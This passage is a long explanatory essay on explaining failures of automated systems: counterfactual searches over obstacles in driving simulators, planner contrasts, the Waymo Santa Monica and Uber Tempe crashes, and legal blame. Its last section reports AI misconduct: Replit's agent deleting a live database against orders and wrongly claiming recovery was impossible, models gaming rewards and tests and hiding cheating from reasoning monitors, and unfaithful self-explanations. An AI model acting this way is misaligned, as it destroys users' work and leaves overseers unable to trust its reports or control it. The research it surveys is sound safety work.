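Yaacov and colleagues tested the search in two simulators, the fairly simple LiteRacer and the more detailed MetaDrive. They used twelve track configurations in LiteRacer and three in MetaDrive, with 100 failing scenes per configuration and 15 to 19 obstacles per scene. They compared the search with an exhaustive one that tries single obstacles, then pairs, then threes, and stops at the first set that works.

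The guided search needed fewer runs in all 75 combinations of track and number of obstacles, with savings ranging from 5% (from 340 runs to 324) to 78% (from 447 to 97). On one short, narrow track with 19 obstacles, it took 2,076 runs instead of 2,816 (apparently averages per scene), a saving of 26%. Judging by the running times of a later experiment on that track, 400 runs take about 8 minutes, so the 740 runs saved would have taken about 15 minutes. That saving is useful to someone analysing hundreds of crashes but makes little difference when investigating one.

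The ICRA paper had found a similar pattern for sufficient explanations in 32 crashes. With 15 obstacles, the guided search took a median of 399 runs, compared with 1,152 for an exhaustive search. With 6 obstacles, the guided search took more runs than the exhaustive one (237 compared with 64) because it first used 200 runs to estimate responsibility.

Yaacov and colleagues also tested whether necessary explanations help find a counterfactual scene, one close to the original in which the failure doesn't happen. They spent a third of the runs on finding necessary explanations and the rest on moving only the obstacles in them. They compared this with moving obstacles at random and with DeCaF, a method from Ghazal, Yusuf and Gaaloul's *Towards Counterfactual Explanation and Assertion Inference for CPS Debugging* (2026). DeCaF learns from earlier passing and failing tests which inputs tend to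 pass, and uses this to look for a passing input near the failing one. In one example, an engine exceeded 4,750 revolutions per minute, and DeCaF prevented this by changing the throttle at two moments and the brake at one.

In LiteRacer, random search and the new method, which is based on necessary explanations, both avoided the original failure in every scene, so success rates there are a poor test. The harder MetaDrive scenes are more informative. On the straight road, with 200 runs per scene, the new method succeeded in 80% of the 100 scenes, random search in 44% and DeCaF in 36%. With 400 runs, the new method also had the smallest average distance from the original scene in 74 of the 75 combinations, counting only scenes where all three methods succeeded.

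DeCaF's poor result on the straight road is weak evidence of how well it works on the problems it was built for, because Ghazal and colleagues designed it for signals that vary over time, such as throttle and brake, not obstacle positions. Unlike a list of obstacles, its output also includes a general rule for avoiding the failure, such as a limit on the throttle during certain seconds. The comparison with random search seems fairer, and is good evidence that knowing which obstacles to move helps.

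### What the explanations leave out

Yaacov and colleagues' definition of a sufficient explanation checks only whether the failure still happens when everything else is removed, although they informally describe such an explanation as enough for a failure even if everything else is changed or removed. A companion paper, *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs* (Yaacov, Kelly and colleagues, 2026), contains a scene in which the difference matters. Its only sufficient explanation consists of obstacles 7, 8 and 9. But removing obstacle 0 alone also prevents the crash, so an engineer would be wrong to assume that 7, 8 and 9 always cause it. The other obstacles must divert the car when obstacle 0 is missing.

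A stricter definition of a sufficient explanation would require the crash to happen whatever the other obstacles do. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) explains that, for neural networks, sufficient and necessary explanations then determine each other, and the necessary ones are exactly the smallest sets that share a member with every sufficient one. Obstacle 0 breaks this rule because it is necessary on its own but belongs to no sufficient explanation. The stricter definition would predict crashes more reliably, but checking it would take far more runs.

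In the same scene, obstacles 0, 5, 7, 8 and 9 all have a degree of responsibility of 1, because removing any one of them prevents the crash. To distinguish between them, the companion paper moves obstacles instead of removing them and defines responsibility as 1/(1 + *d*), where *d* is the smallest change found that alters the outcome. Obstacle 8 scores 0.90 and obstacle 0 scores 0.36, so obstacle 0 must move about sixteen times as far to change the outcome. For a car that passes obstacles by a few centimetres, measuring movement seems more sensible than measuring presence or absence. Ranking obstacles by this score also reduced the number of runs needed to find sufficient explanations.

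A necessary explanation has a different weakness. It guarantees only that the car avoids the original crash, so the explanation still counts as successful if the car hits another obstacle instead. That is reasonable for explaining one crash, but someone who wants a safe scene should also check that the car reaches the end of the track.

The obstacles also stand still and don't affect one another, which is rarely true of traffic. In the San Francisco accident, removing the Nissan from the scene while leaving the pedestrian in front of the taxi would make no sense, because the Nissan threw her there. A model of that accident needs an equation connecting the two, just as the bottle example needed variables for the hits. Elimelech and colleagues acknowledge that more detailed models would describe such systems better but would require much more computation.

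An investigator of a real crash first has to reproduce it in a simulator. Replaying recorded sensor data, as Uber did after Tempe, is not enough, because the car may take another path once an obstacle is removed, and the simulator then has to generate what the sensors would have recorded. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) warns that a simulated result only approximates the real one, and describes comparing two simulators and relying more on tests where they agree.

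Even a realistic simulator may give different results when it runs the same scene twice. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) reports that several common simulators have this problem. According to *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026), Osikowicz and colleagues found that a third of the driving scenarios they ran in the CARLA simulator were potentially affected. Yaacov and colleagues, however, assume that only the obstacles can change the outcome. If one run in a hundred gave a wrong result at random, 50 sample runs would have about a 40% chance of including at least one. A single run that avoided the failure by chance could then make a harmless obstacle look like the cause. Repeating each important run would reduce this risk.

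The most serious limitation for repairing a controller is that the explanations identify features of the scene, not the fault in the controller. In Tempe, the woman crossing the road would have been a necessary explanation on her own, because the collision would not have happened without her, but knowing this doesn't help an engineer. A car company can't remove people from roads the way a warehouse manager can move a shelf that confuses a robot. The explanations could still help by reducing a complicated crash to a short test, but the experiments measured simulation runs and distances, not whether engineers found faults faster.

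The variables in Halpern and Pearl's theory don't have to be obstacles, though. *Robot Pouring* (2025) applies actual causation to a robot's own action settings to find out why it spilled something. Variables could also stand for features of the software, such as Uber's repairs after the Tempe collision, which the company simulated all together. Five such changes have only 32 combinations, so simulating every combination would have shown the smallest set that prevented the collision.

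## Did the controller have a safer alternative?

A necessary explanation shows what to change in the scene, but it is usually more useful to know whether the controller could have acted differently. Companies often say it could not. In January 2026, a driver opened a parked car's door in front of a Zoox robotaxi, which hit the door. Koopman, in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, quotes the company as saying "contact was unavoidable".

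Whether such a statement is true depends on what counts as an available alternative. There are at least four senses:

- Physically possible: the machine could have carried out the action at that moment, given its speed, its brakes and the space around it.
- Permitted: the action belonged to the set the controller could choose from, and no constraint excluded it.
- Considered: the controller evaluated the action and rejected it.
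- Open earlier: a designer or operator could have decided something else beforehand, such as a lower speed or another route.

An action can be available in one sense but not in another. The A* planner, for instance, could have reached cell X but never considered it. In Tempe, Uber's car could physically have braked hard 1.2 seconds before impact, but its software didn't permit this for another second. A controller can also consider an action that is impossible, such as stopping within 20 metres on a road it doesn't know is icy.

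How much an explanation adds depends on the sense in which a safer alternative was available. To find out what was physically possible, an investigator needs speeds, distances and the state of the road, and the controller's reasons are irrelevant. The program's constraints usually show what was permitted. Only the trace can show what the controller considered. A purely reactive policy never considers alternatives, so it would be wrong to claim that it rejected the safer option. People made the earlier decisions, so the alternatives open at that stage don't appear in the trace, but an explanation can show which decision to look at.

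### A pedestrian recognised 0.6 seconds late

Suppose a car is travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h). It starts to brake 0.5 seconds after recognising a danger and slows at 7 m/s². Its stopping distance is the distance it covers in those 0.5 seconds plus its braking distance:

*vt* + *v*²/2*a* = 15 × 0.5 + 15²/(2 × 7) = 7.5 + 16.1 = 23.6 m

A pedestrian steps into the car's path and becomes visible 30 metres ahead. The software takes 0.6 seconds to recognise her, during which the car travels 9 metres. It travels another 7.5 metres before the brakes take effect, which leaves 13.5 metres to slow down. The square of its speed at impact is 15² − 2 × 7 × 13.5 = 36, so it hits her at 6 m/s.

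When she became visible, the car could have stopped with 6.4 metres to spare. By the time the software recognised her 0.6 seconds later, the car needed 2.6 metres more than it had to stop. A company that considers only the time after recognition can therefore truthfully say that no braking within the car's limits would have prevented the collision. But its own software caused the delay, and the car could still have stopped in time if the delay had been no more than 0.43 seconds.

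A lower speed would have made up for the delay. At 12 m/s, the car travels 7.2 metres before it recognises her and needs another 16.3 metres to stop, which leaves 6.5 metres. Any approach speed below about 14.2 m/s, only 3 km/h slower than the car was going, would have been enough.

Whether a safe stop was possible also depends on where the limit of 7 m/s² comes from. Stopping within the last 13.5 metres would have required braking at 8.3 m/s². If the tyres could not grip that hard, a safe stop was physically impossible at recognition. If they could, and 7 m/s² was a software limit like the one Uber had set, a safe stop was physically possible but the software prevented it.

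| Sense | Was there a safer alternative? | What shows it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Physically possible | Yes when she became visible. At recognition, only if the tyres could manage 8.3 m/s². | Speed, distance and a brake test |
| Permitted | Not at recognition, because of the 7 m/s² limit. | The program |
| Considered | Not before recognition, because the controller didn't know about her. | The trace |
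| Open earlier | Yes, by approaching at 14 m/s or recognising her within 0.4 seconds. | Design records and tests |

Researchers also have to choose the moment from which to look for a safer alternative. *ReactBench-AD* (2026) tests whether driving networks react to obstacles inserted into recorded scenes. It labels a collision unavoidable if no constant braking rate up to 8 m/s² along the recorded path would prevent it. With a look-ahead time of half a second, collisions were labelled unavoidable in 22% of the scenes in one of its two collections and 28% in the other. With longer look-ahead times, none were. The label doesn't depend on the network being tested, so the comparison between networks is fair. However, it takes the car's speed as given and ignores steering, so it would be a poor definition for an accident investigation.

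### Asking a planner "why not that?"

A planner with an explicit goal, constraints and costs can answer questions about alternatives it never considered. The procedure, contrastive planning, has three steps.

1. Turn the alternative into a constraint, such as "the route must use corridor B".
2. Plan again with the same goal and costs and the added constraint.
3. Compare the costs of the two plans.

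In *Model-Based Explanation for Automated Decision Making*, Garlan (2021) describes work with Roykrong Sukkerd and Reid Simmons on a robot that crosses a building. Its planner tries to keep travel time, expected collisions and intrusion on private offices low. The robot's plan takes 5 minutes, has 0.2 expected collisions and is somewhat intrusive. A more direct route would take 4 minutes, have 0.4 expected collisions and be very intrusive. The robot explains that saving a minute is not worth the additional collisions and intrusion.

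This explanation also reveals something about how the designer weighed collisions against travel time. If intrusion is left out, the robot accepts one extra minute to avoid 0.2 collisions, so the weight on a collision must be more than five minutes of travel. A weight only slightly above five minutes would be reasonable for bumping into chairs but alarming for bumping into people. Setting a different weight was an alternative available to the designer earlier.

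If nobody names an alternative, the program searches for one. For each objective in turn, it looks for the best plan that improves on the current plan's result for that objective. Some of these plans differ too little from the original to show a real trade-off, so the method can penalise small improvements.

Users can also ask about the order of events, for instance why the robot didn't wait until somebody had moved an obstacle. The program turns this into a formula in temporal logic, a notation for statements such as "wait until there is no obstacle", and makes a plan that satisfies it. Users need to word the condition carefully, because a robot that has to "use corridor B" may drive into B, turn round and take its original route. Garlan's proposal therefore lets them add constraints until the question is the one they meant.

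The comparison uses the planner's own model and costs. If the forced plan has a lower cost, the original search failed to find a better plan. If it has a higher cost, the planner's choice was consistent with its costs, but those costs may be wrong. The comparison also doesn't show that the controller considered the alternative at the time, because the forced plan didn't exist until somebody asked for it.

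After an accident, it would make sense to do the comparison twice. Suppose a van failed to brake for a pedestrian. An engineer first forces it to brake using the state estimate stored in its trace, then repeats the test using the true state of the road. If braking looks worse with the stored estimate but better with the true state, the fault lies in perception. If braking looks worse both times, the engineer should examine the costs or the planner's predictions.

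Some evidence suggests that contrasts help people judge a plan. In one experiment, 99 participants judged whether the robot's plan was the best one for a given set of preferences. The 49 who also saw the plan contrasted with an alternative were 3.8 times as likely to be right (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 7.1), though this presumably refers to odds, since the figure comes from a logistic regression. Participants without the contrast tended to agree with the robot even when its plan didn't suit their preferences. But the program had picked the alternatives, and the robot had not yet done anything. Garlan outlines a similar study of users' own questions but gives no results, and that study would not directly show whether contrasts help people investigate accidents.

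### No plan exists, or the search found none

Sometimes the planner returns no plan when someone forces an alternative. This may mean that no such plan exists, or only that the search stopped before finding one.

Suppose the nuclear-store rover is 0.8 metres wide and must stay 1 metre away from every drum, so it needs gaps of at least 2.8 metres. If every route to waypoint X crosses a row of drums and the widest gap is 2.5 metres, no acceptable route exists, and anyone can check this by measuring the gaps. But if a search stops at a one-second time limit without finding a route, an acceptable one may still exist among those it didn't try. Many motion planners try random movements. More attempts make them more likely to find a route if there is one, but no number of attempts can prove that there isn't.

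If a search goes through every reachable state without reaching the goal, it proves that the goal is unreachable, provided the program is correct. In 2017, Salomé Eriksson, Gabriele Röger and Malte Helmert showed how a planner can produce a certificate of this, which a separate program can check without repeating the search or relying on the planner to be correct. One kind of certificate is a set of states that contains the start, doesn't contain the goal, and has no action leading out of it. For the rover, this would be every position on the near side of the drums.

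Even a proof holds only for the planner's model. If the map consists of one-metre squares, the planner may treat a gap that is just wide enough to pass through as closed. If the model has no action for asking a person to move a drum, the proof doesn't cover that option. So a sound proof can show that no plan the model permits would have worked, even though another physically possible plan would have.

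In the braking example, the arithmetic is a proof about braking. Using the full 7 m/s² throughout gives the shortest stop, so if that fails, all gentler braking fails too. It proves nothing about swerving. If the car's planner had tried 500 trajectories that included steering and found a collision in each, it would only have failed to find a way out. If the software stores the same message for both cases, an investigator may take a time limit for an impossibility. (A language-model agent can also claim that recovery is impossible without having searched at all, and one did so when recovery was possible.)

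When a planner cannot meet a request, it can still return something more helpful than a refusal. Garlan suggests finding the plan that follows as much as possible of the sequence of states the user asked for. The rover could show how near it can get to X, and an inspector could see which drum is in the way.

### Santa Monica: replaying a crash with another driver

After a crash, engineers usually test alternatives by counterfactual replay. They reconstruct the scene from recordings, replace the driver or its behaviour, and simulate what would have happened. Waymo published the result of such a comparison after one of its cars hit a child.

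On 23 January 2026, at about 8:30 a.m., a driverless Waymo car struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She had minor injuries. According to preliminary findings in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and was driving north at 17 mph. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one and crossed quickly between it and the large SUV in front of it. The car braked but hit her near its front-right headlight. The speed limit there was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone had ended about 40 feet earlier.

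Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) claims that the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. It doesn't call the collision unavoidable, but it cites what the company calls its peer-reviewed model to claim that a "fully attentive human driver" would have hit her at about 14 mph in the same situation. The post doesn't name the model or show the calculation. The NTSB findings confirm the 17 mph but give no impact speed, detection time or probable cause, so for now the comparison depends on Waymo's figures.

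#### Which driver?

Koopman thinks the comparison is along the lines of NIEON, Waymo's model of a non-impaired driver with eyes on the conflict. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company uses the model to test new software. The model driver is never drunk or distracted, and Kusano and colleagues acknowledge that no human population drives this well. The model also calculates the results of braking, swerving left and swerving right, and keeps the best one, whereas a person would have to choose. In reconstructions of fatal crashes, replacing the driver who had to respond with the model removed 84% of the risk of serious injury.

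This is a demanding standard for reactions. But the model covers only how a driver responds when another road user does something surprising, not how the driver approached the situation. Kusano and colleagues also compare cars with the model over groups of scenarios, because they don't consider it feasible for a car to beat the model in every one. Applying such a model to a single crash is riskier, because errors in one reconstruction can't be balanced by errors in others.

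Koopman would compare the car with a careful and competent human driver, who adjusts to the risks before a child appears. He told Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) that such a driver would have avoided the panic stop by driving differently amid the chaos of school drop-off, or by taking another route. Another route may not have been realistic, because the car had just dropped off a passenger at the school. His criticism of cars that "obliviously" drive at the speed limit doesn't quite fit either, since this one was 8 mph below it, though he wrote before the NTSB published that figure. His criticism of the comparison itself seems right, because a driver who reacts quickly doesn't necessarily approach carefully.

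A careful driver is harder to simulate. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) lists awareness of risk as the quality that makes a reference driver careful, but somebody still has to decide how slowly a careful person would pass a queue of cars outside a school. *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving* (Reddy, Nassif and colleagues, 2024) criticizes simulated tests for concentrating on avoiding collisions and lacking a way to assess good driving as a whole.

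#### From which moment?

*Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) explains that real traffic conflicts often have no clear moment from which to time a driver's response. The approach it builds on starts timing when the evidence becomes surprising, which depends on what the driver expected. For example, a driver who has noticed children getting out of cars may respond to the first glimpse of a head between two bumpers.

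If the car and the human both brake at a constant 7 m/s², starting to brake about 0.3 seconds earlier reduces the speed at which the girl is hit from 14 mph to 6 mph. This is a rough estimate, partly because NIEON builds up its braking gradually. Still, a human who responded 0.3 seconds sooner than Waymo's model assumes would have done about as well as the car.

The approach speed matters even more. Under constant braking, the square of a car's speed falls by the same amount with every metre travelled. This car slowed from 17 mph to 6 mph before contact, so the square of its speed fell by 253 (17² − 6²). A car that began to brake at the same spot from any speed below √253, about 15.9 mph, would have stopped before reaching her. If Waymo's figures are correct, the same car would not have touched her at 15 mph, the limit in the zone it had just left.

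| Driver | Speed when the girl appeared | Speed at contact |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Waymo's car | 17 mph | Under 6 mph (Waymo's figure) |
| Attentive human in Waymo's model | 17 mph | About 14 mph (Waymo's figure) |
| Waymo's car, approaching more slowly | 15 mph | No contact (rough calculation) |
| Human who brakes 0.3 seconds later than the car, approaching more slowly | 11 mph | No contact (rough calculation) |

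Waymo and Koopman can both be right, because their comparisons start at different moments. Waymo says its car reacted better than an attentive human would have, and Koopman says a slower driver with ordinary reactions would have avoided the collision.

NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, also starts earlier. Its *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) opened an investigation into whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the school, the hour and the children nearby. Knowing why the car was doing 17 mph would help answer this. It may have slowed down because of the children or still have been accelerating towards 25 mph after its last turn. Video and physics can't settle which, but the car's trace might. NHTSA asked for the car's planned paths, its predictions of other people's movements, any simulations and a brief explanation of its decision-making. The public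 copy of Waymo's reply doesn't include the answers. In November 2026, a Reuters report in The Straits Times on the separate school-bus query mentioned the Santa Monica investigation but no outcome.

#### In which simulator?

The girl came from the car's left and collided with the right side of its front, so she had almost crossed its path. A child running at 3 m/s covers half a metre in less than 0.2 seconds, so a car that arrived slightly later might have missed her without stopping. The rough calculations above don't account for this, because they only cover whether the car would stop before the point of contact. Any simulation has to include an assumption about her movements, such as whether she keeps running, freezes or turns back when she hears the brakes, and the impact speed may depend on that assumption.

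The descriptions of the scene also differ. NHTSA said the girl was behind a double-parked SUV, while the NTSB, which had video, described a queue at a stop sign. Missy Cummings, a former NHTSA adviser, told Axios that Waymo should release its video, including what the child was doing before she emerged. The video would help outsiders determine when an alert driver could first have noticed her. The sensors are another source of error. Kusano and colleagues feed the software recorded or simulated sensor data because noise in that data can affect how the software performs in emergencies.

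A replay that starts early enough can also make a more dangerous way of driving look safer. If the car had driven at 25 mph from the last corner, it might have passed before the girl stepped out, and a simulation would count this as a collision avoided. But whether a different way of driving is safer depends on how it performs on many similar mornings, with children stepping out at different moments, and on most of them 15 mph would be safer than 25.

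### Does having no alternative excuse anyone?

In 1969, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued against the common principle that a person is morally responsible for an action only if they could have done otherwise. In his example, Black wants Jones to perform a certain action, and can and will make him do it if Jones is about to decide against it. Jones decides to perform the action for his own reasons, so Black does nothing. Jones could not have done otherwise, but he seems just as responsible as if Black had not been there. Frankfurt concluded that a lack of alternatives excuses people only if it is the sole reason they acted as they did.

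Critics ask how Black knows what Jones is about to decide. If some earlier sign guarantees the decision, the example assumes that Jones's choices are determined, and those who think determinism rules out responsibility won't accept that he is responsible. If the sign doesn't guarantee it, Jones could still have decided differently. Philosophers still disagree about whether a better example can avoid this dilemma.

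Accident investigators can use the underlying point without settling the dispute or treating the controller as morally responsible. Suppose a car's brake line bursts without warning, and at the same moment its software fails to detect a pedestrian. The company might say that its software made no difference because the car couldn't have braked. But the software never sent a braking command, so the car would have hit her even with working brakes. Investigators can use the trace to distinguish this case from one in which the software did send the command. The burst line doesn't excuse the people who built the software, and every other car in the fleet still has the same software fault.

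Joseph Halpern and the cognitive scientist Max Kleiman-Weiner proposed a numerical definition of blameworthiness in 2018. It compares the action taken, *a*, with an alternative, *a*′:

blameworthiness = δ × (*N* − max(*c*(*a*′) − *c*(*a*), 0)) / *N*

Here δ is how much more likely the bad outcome was with *a* than with *a*′, or 0 if it was no more likely. The actions' costs are *c*(*a*) and *c*(*a*′), and the agent is less to blame if *a*′ would have demanded a lot from it. The number *N*, which must be larger than any of the costs, determines how much less. The overall degree of blame is the highest result for any available alternative.

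Suppose the car that recognised a pedestrian 0.6 seconds late could neither swerve nor brake harder. Once it recognised the pedestrian, a collision was certain whatever it did, so its δ is 0. Now suppose the engineers who chose its approach speed believed that someone steps out on one pass in a thousand, and that this always leads to a collision at 15 m/s and never at 12 m/s. Their δ is then 0.001. If driving more slowly costs 2 units and *N* is 10, their degree of blameworthiness is 0.001 × 8/10 = 0.0008. The figure is small because it covers the risk of a single pass.

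The probabilities can be the agent's own beliefs or those a reasonable agent would have had. Engineers who never thought about pedestrians would have a blameworthiness of 0 if judged by their own beliefs. That seems too generous, so a reasonable agent's beliefs are the better choice for negligence. Blameworthiness also depends on which outcome is being judged. Braking at recognition could not prevent contact, but it cut the impact speed from 15 m/s to 6 m/s, which removed 84% of the energy. A controller that did not brake because a collision was certain would not be blameworthy for the contact, but its designers could well be blameworthy for the severity of the injuries.

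American product liability law has a test for safer alternatives that were available before the failure. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), a design is defective if a reasonable alternative design could have reduced or avoided foreseeable risks of harm, and the product is not reasonably safe without it. The injured person normally has to show such an alternative but doesn't have to build a prototype. The Restatement is not law, and states differ. In California, since *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a manufacturer whose design caused an injury may have to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. This could matter a lot for automated cars, because the manufacturer has the recordings and the simulator.

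The test applies most directly to companies that sell a product. Waymo runs its own taxi service, so a court might instead ask whether it drove negligently, and courts have not settled how to treat driving software. Either way, showing that the car had no safer option once the child appeared would not be a complete defence. Discussing negligence, Koopman calls models of reactions useful but insufficient, because they don't cover a failure to respond to an obviously risky setting.

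In Santa Monica, the car could have been designed to keep to 15 mph beside a queue of cars near a school at drop-off time. Compared with 17 mph, this would add less than two seconds per 100 metres, and children running out between cars at that hour are foreseeable. But the choice of 15 mph relies on knowing how this crash went, and that speed might be too fast if the next child steps out two metres closer. A car that slows down for every queue could also cause rear-end collisions. Waymo could test such a rule on recordings of many school mornings, which would be much better evidence than one replay.

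The alternative design depends on why the car was driving at 17 mph. If a rule made the car cautious in the 15 mph zone and stopped applying at the sign, the company could extend the rule. If a neural policy produced that speed without such a rule, the company would have to retrain it or add a separate speed limit. Retraining could also change the car's behaviour elsewhere, so an injured person would find it harder to show in advance that the retrained version is a reasonable alternative.

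## Can a language-model agent's account of its own failure be trusted?

Engineers have to experiment on a neural policy to find out why it drove at 17 mph. Anyone can ask a language-model agent why it did something and get a fluent answer within seconds. But the answer may be wrong, and acting on it can make a failure worse.

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. According to his posts on X, he had told the agent to make no more changes without his permission. It deleted the app's live database anyway, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. When he asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had panicked after a query came back empty. It also told him that the data was gone for good because Replit's rollback function could not restore a database, but the rollback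 worked when Lemkin tried it.

The missing data confirmed that the agent had deleted the database. The rollback refuted its claim that recovery was impossible, and Lemkin could have lost the data if he had believed that claim. It may have been a guess, since Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, later said the agent had lacked access to the proper internal documentation. The only evidence that the agent "panicked" is its own statement. People who destroy data by mistake often say that they panicked, and a program trained on their writing can produce the same sentence whatever led to the deletion.

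An agent's reasoning text, later answers and internal activity can provide evidence of why it acted, in addition to the actions themselves. Suppose a coding agent is told to make a program pass its tests, and it deletes the one test that fails.

| Evidence | What it could reveal | How it could mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reasoning text written before the deletion | The plan, the options the agent considered and how it read its instructions | The text may omit what drove the choice, or argue for a choice the network had already made |
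| An answer to a question asked afterwards | Violations that nobody has noticed yet, without a search through the logs | The model may compose a likely-sounding story from the text in front of it |
| The network's internal activity | Steps that appear in no text | Researchers can interpret only part of the activity, and they choose the labels themselves |

### Reasoning written before the action

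A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and everything it has written so far becomes part of its input. Its written reasoning can therefore affect what it produces next. If a task needs more steps than the network can perform between one token and the next, the model has to write intermediate results in the text, where a reader can follow them. For an easy choice, the network may not need the text, and the reasoning it writes can then have little to do with the choice.

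In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested how often a model's written reasoning leaves out something that mattered. They gave models multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with one. Some hints were harmless, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. Others were suspect, such as an answer that the model had supposedly obtained through unauthorised access. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably made the difference, and its reasoning should have mentioned it. After correcting for switches that happen by chance, the researchers found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. The reasoning that omitted the hint was longer on average, so the models weren't leaving it out to save space.

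Another experiment in the same paper is closer to a real failure. The researchers trained models in six environments that mistakenly rewarded wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the mistake on more than 99% of prompts, but in five of the environments their reasoning mentioned it less than 2% of the time. An investigator who read only that reasoning would usually have found arguments for the wrong answers and no mention of the mistaken reward that led to them.

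These results don't necessarily apply to harder tasks, because following a hint takes almost no reasoning. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind made this objection in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025). They made the unwanted behaviour hard enough that the models had to reason about it in text, and found that the models could then hide it from a monitor only with substantial help, such as detailed strategies written by people. So a model's failure to mention a hint doesn't imply that an agent could plan a break-in over several days without writing about it.

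How a company trains its models also affects what their written reasoning reveals. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had one language model read the reasoning of a more capable one working on coding tasks. In one test, this monitor caught 95% of the cheating, compared with 60% for a monitor that saw only the actions. The researchers then penalised the model during training whenever the monitor flagged its reasoning. After enough of this training, the model still cheated but no longer wrote about it. A developer that trains its models to produce innocent-looking reasoning may therefore be destroying evidence it will need later.

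Researchers call reasoning text monitorable if a reader can use it to predict what the model does, including whether it misbehaves. Monitorability is a weaker requirement than faithfulness, because text that omits some causes of an action can still reveal cheating. In late 2025, OpenAI compared models on 13 monitorability evaluations and found that most leading models were fairly monitorable, and more so when they reasoned for longer. In September 2026, however, the company reported that reasoning had become less monitorable in its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. A company has little reason to invent such a result about its own product. The decline also means that the encouraging figures from 2025 may not hold for an agent that fails today.

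### Answers given afterwards

A language model can misdescribe how it did even simple arithmetic. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One group of internal features estimated the rough size of the sum, while another worked out that numbers ending in 6 and 9 give a sum ending in 5. Together they produced 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

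The model gave the explanation people give for addition, which it had read many times. It had learned to add in a different way, through training on the answers, and there's no sign that it had access to its own method and concealed it. The episode is better evidence of where the explanation came from than of the model's honesty. Similarly, if an agent deleted a test and then explained why, it might describe what a careful programmer would have been thinking rather than what led it to delete the test.

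Models seem to have some knowledge of themselves beyond what they have read. In 2024, Felix Binder and colleagues trained models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, compared with 31.8% for GPT-4o trained on the same record of Llama's behaviour. The advantage suggests Llama used information that wasn't in the record. But in 2025, Siyuan Song, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald asked models about their own knowledge of grammar and word prediction and found no such advantage after accounting for how similar the models were to each other.

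Lindsey tested introspection more directly in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). He recorded the pattern of activity that goes with a concept, added it to a model's activity during an unrelated conversation, and asked whether the model detected anything unusual. Claude Opus 4.1 hardly ever reported a concept when none had been added, so the ability is real, but even at the best setting it detected and named the concept only about 20% of the time.

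Another of his experiments matters more for an inquiry. Lindsey put an out-of-place word into a model's reply and then asked whether the model had meant to write it. The model usually answered that the word was an accident. When he also added the concept behind the word to the model's earlier activity, the model tended to accept the word as its own and make up a reason for it. The model was apparently checking something internal before it answered, not just repeating stock phrases. But Lindsey had altered what it checked, so it claimed that it had meant to write a word it had not chosen.

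*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* tested whether explanations help to predict models' behaviour, using 18 models and 7,000 altered questions. A model's explanations of itself were more useful than other models' explanations of it, even when the other models were stronger. However, 5% to 15% of the self-explanations, depending on the model, were badly misleading. Someone investigating a single failure can't tell from the wording whether the explanation is one of these.

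#### Training a model to confess

OpenAI has tried to make models' later accounts of their behavior more reliable by rewarding honesty separately. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), Manas Joglekar and colleagues trained a version of GPT-5 to write a confession after its answer. The confession lists the instructions that applied, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and reports any doubts. A grader scores it only for honesty. This score does not affect the reward for the answer, so the model loses no reward by admitting that it cheated.

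In one test, the model had to write code to solve a mathematical problem within nanoseconds, which no program could do. It set the timer to zero so the code appeared to pass, then reported this in its confession. Across evaluations designed to provoke violations, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average.

That figure is a share of all cases, including those without a violation, so it is easy to misread. If a model broke an instruction in 10% of its runs and 4.4% of all runs contained an unconfessed violation, it would have failed to confess 44% of its violations. Many of the missed confessions seem to have occurred because the model failed to detect that it had broken an instruction. More training in honesty may not help much with those.

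A confession also describes what the model did but mostly doesn't explain why. After the Replit deletion, Lemkin would have learned at once from an accurate confession that the agent had ignored his instruction. The confession might not have corrected the false statement about the rollback, because an agent that believes a false statement won't report it as false.

### Evidence from inside the model

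Anthropic's researchers could contradict the model's account of its arithmetic because they had also examined its internal activity. They had trained a second, more readable network to reproduce that activity as a combination of features, each of which responds to something a person can describe, such as "a number ending in 9". They then traced how the features influenced one another on the way to the answer. They tested this by suppressing or replacing a feature in the original model and checking whether the answer changed as expected. This is the same test as deleting the pedestrian from a car's sensor data and rerunning the software, except that it changes the model's internal activity instead of its input.

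Examining a model's internal features can also show when its written reasoning works backwards from an answer. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for a calculation involving the cosine of a large number, which it couldn't work out, and told it that somebody had got 4 by hand. The model wrote down a cosine that would give 4 after the remaining steps. The internal features showed that it had used the suggested answer to choose this value, although the written steps looked like an ordinary calculation.

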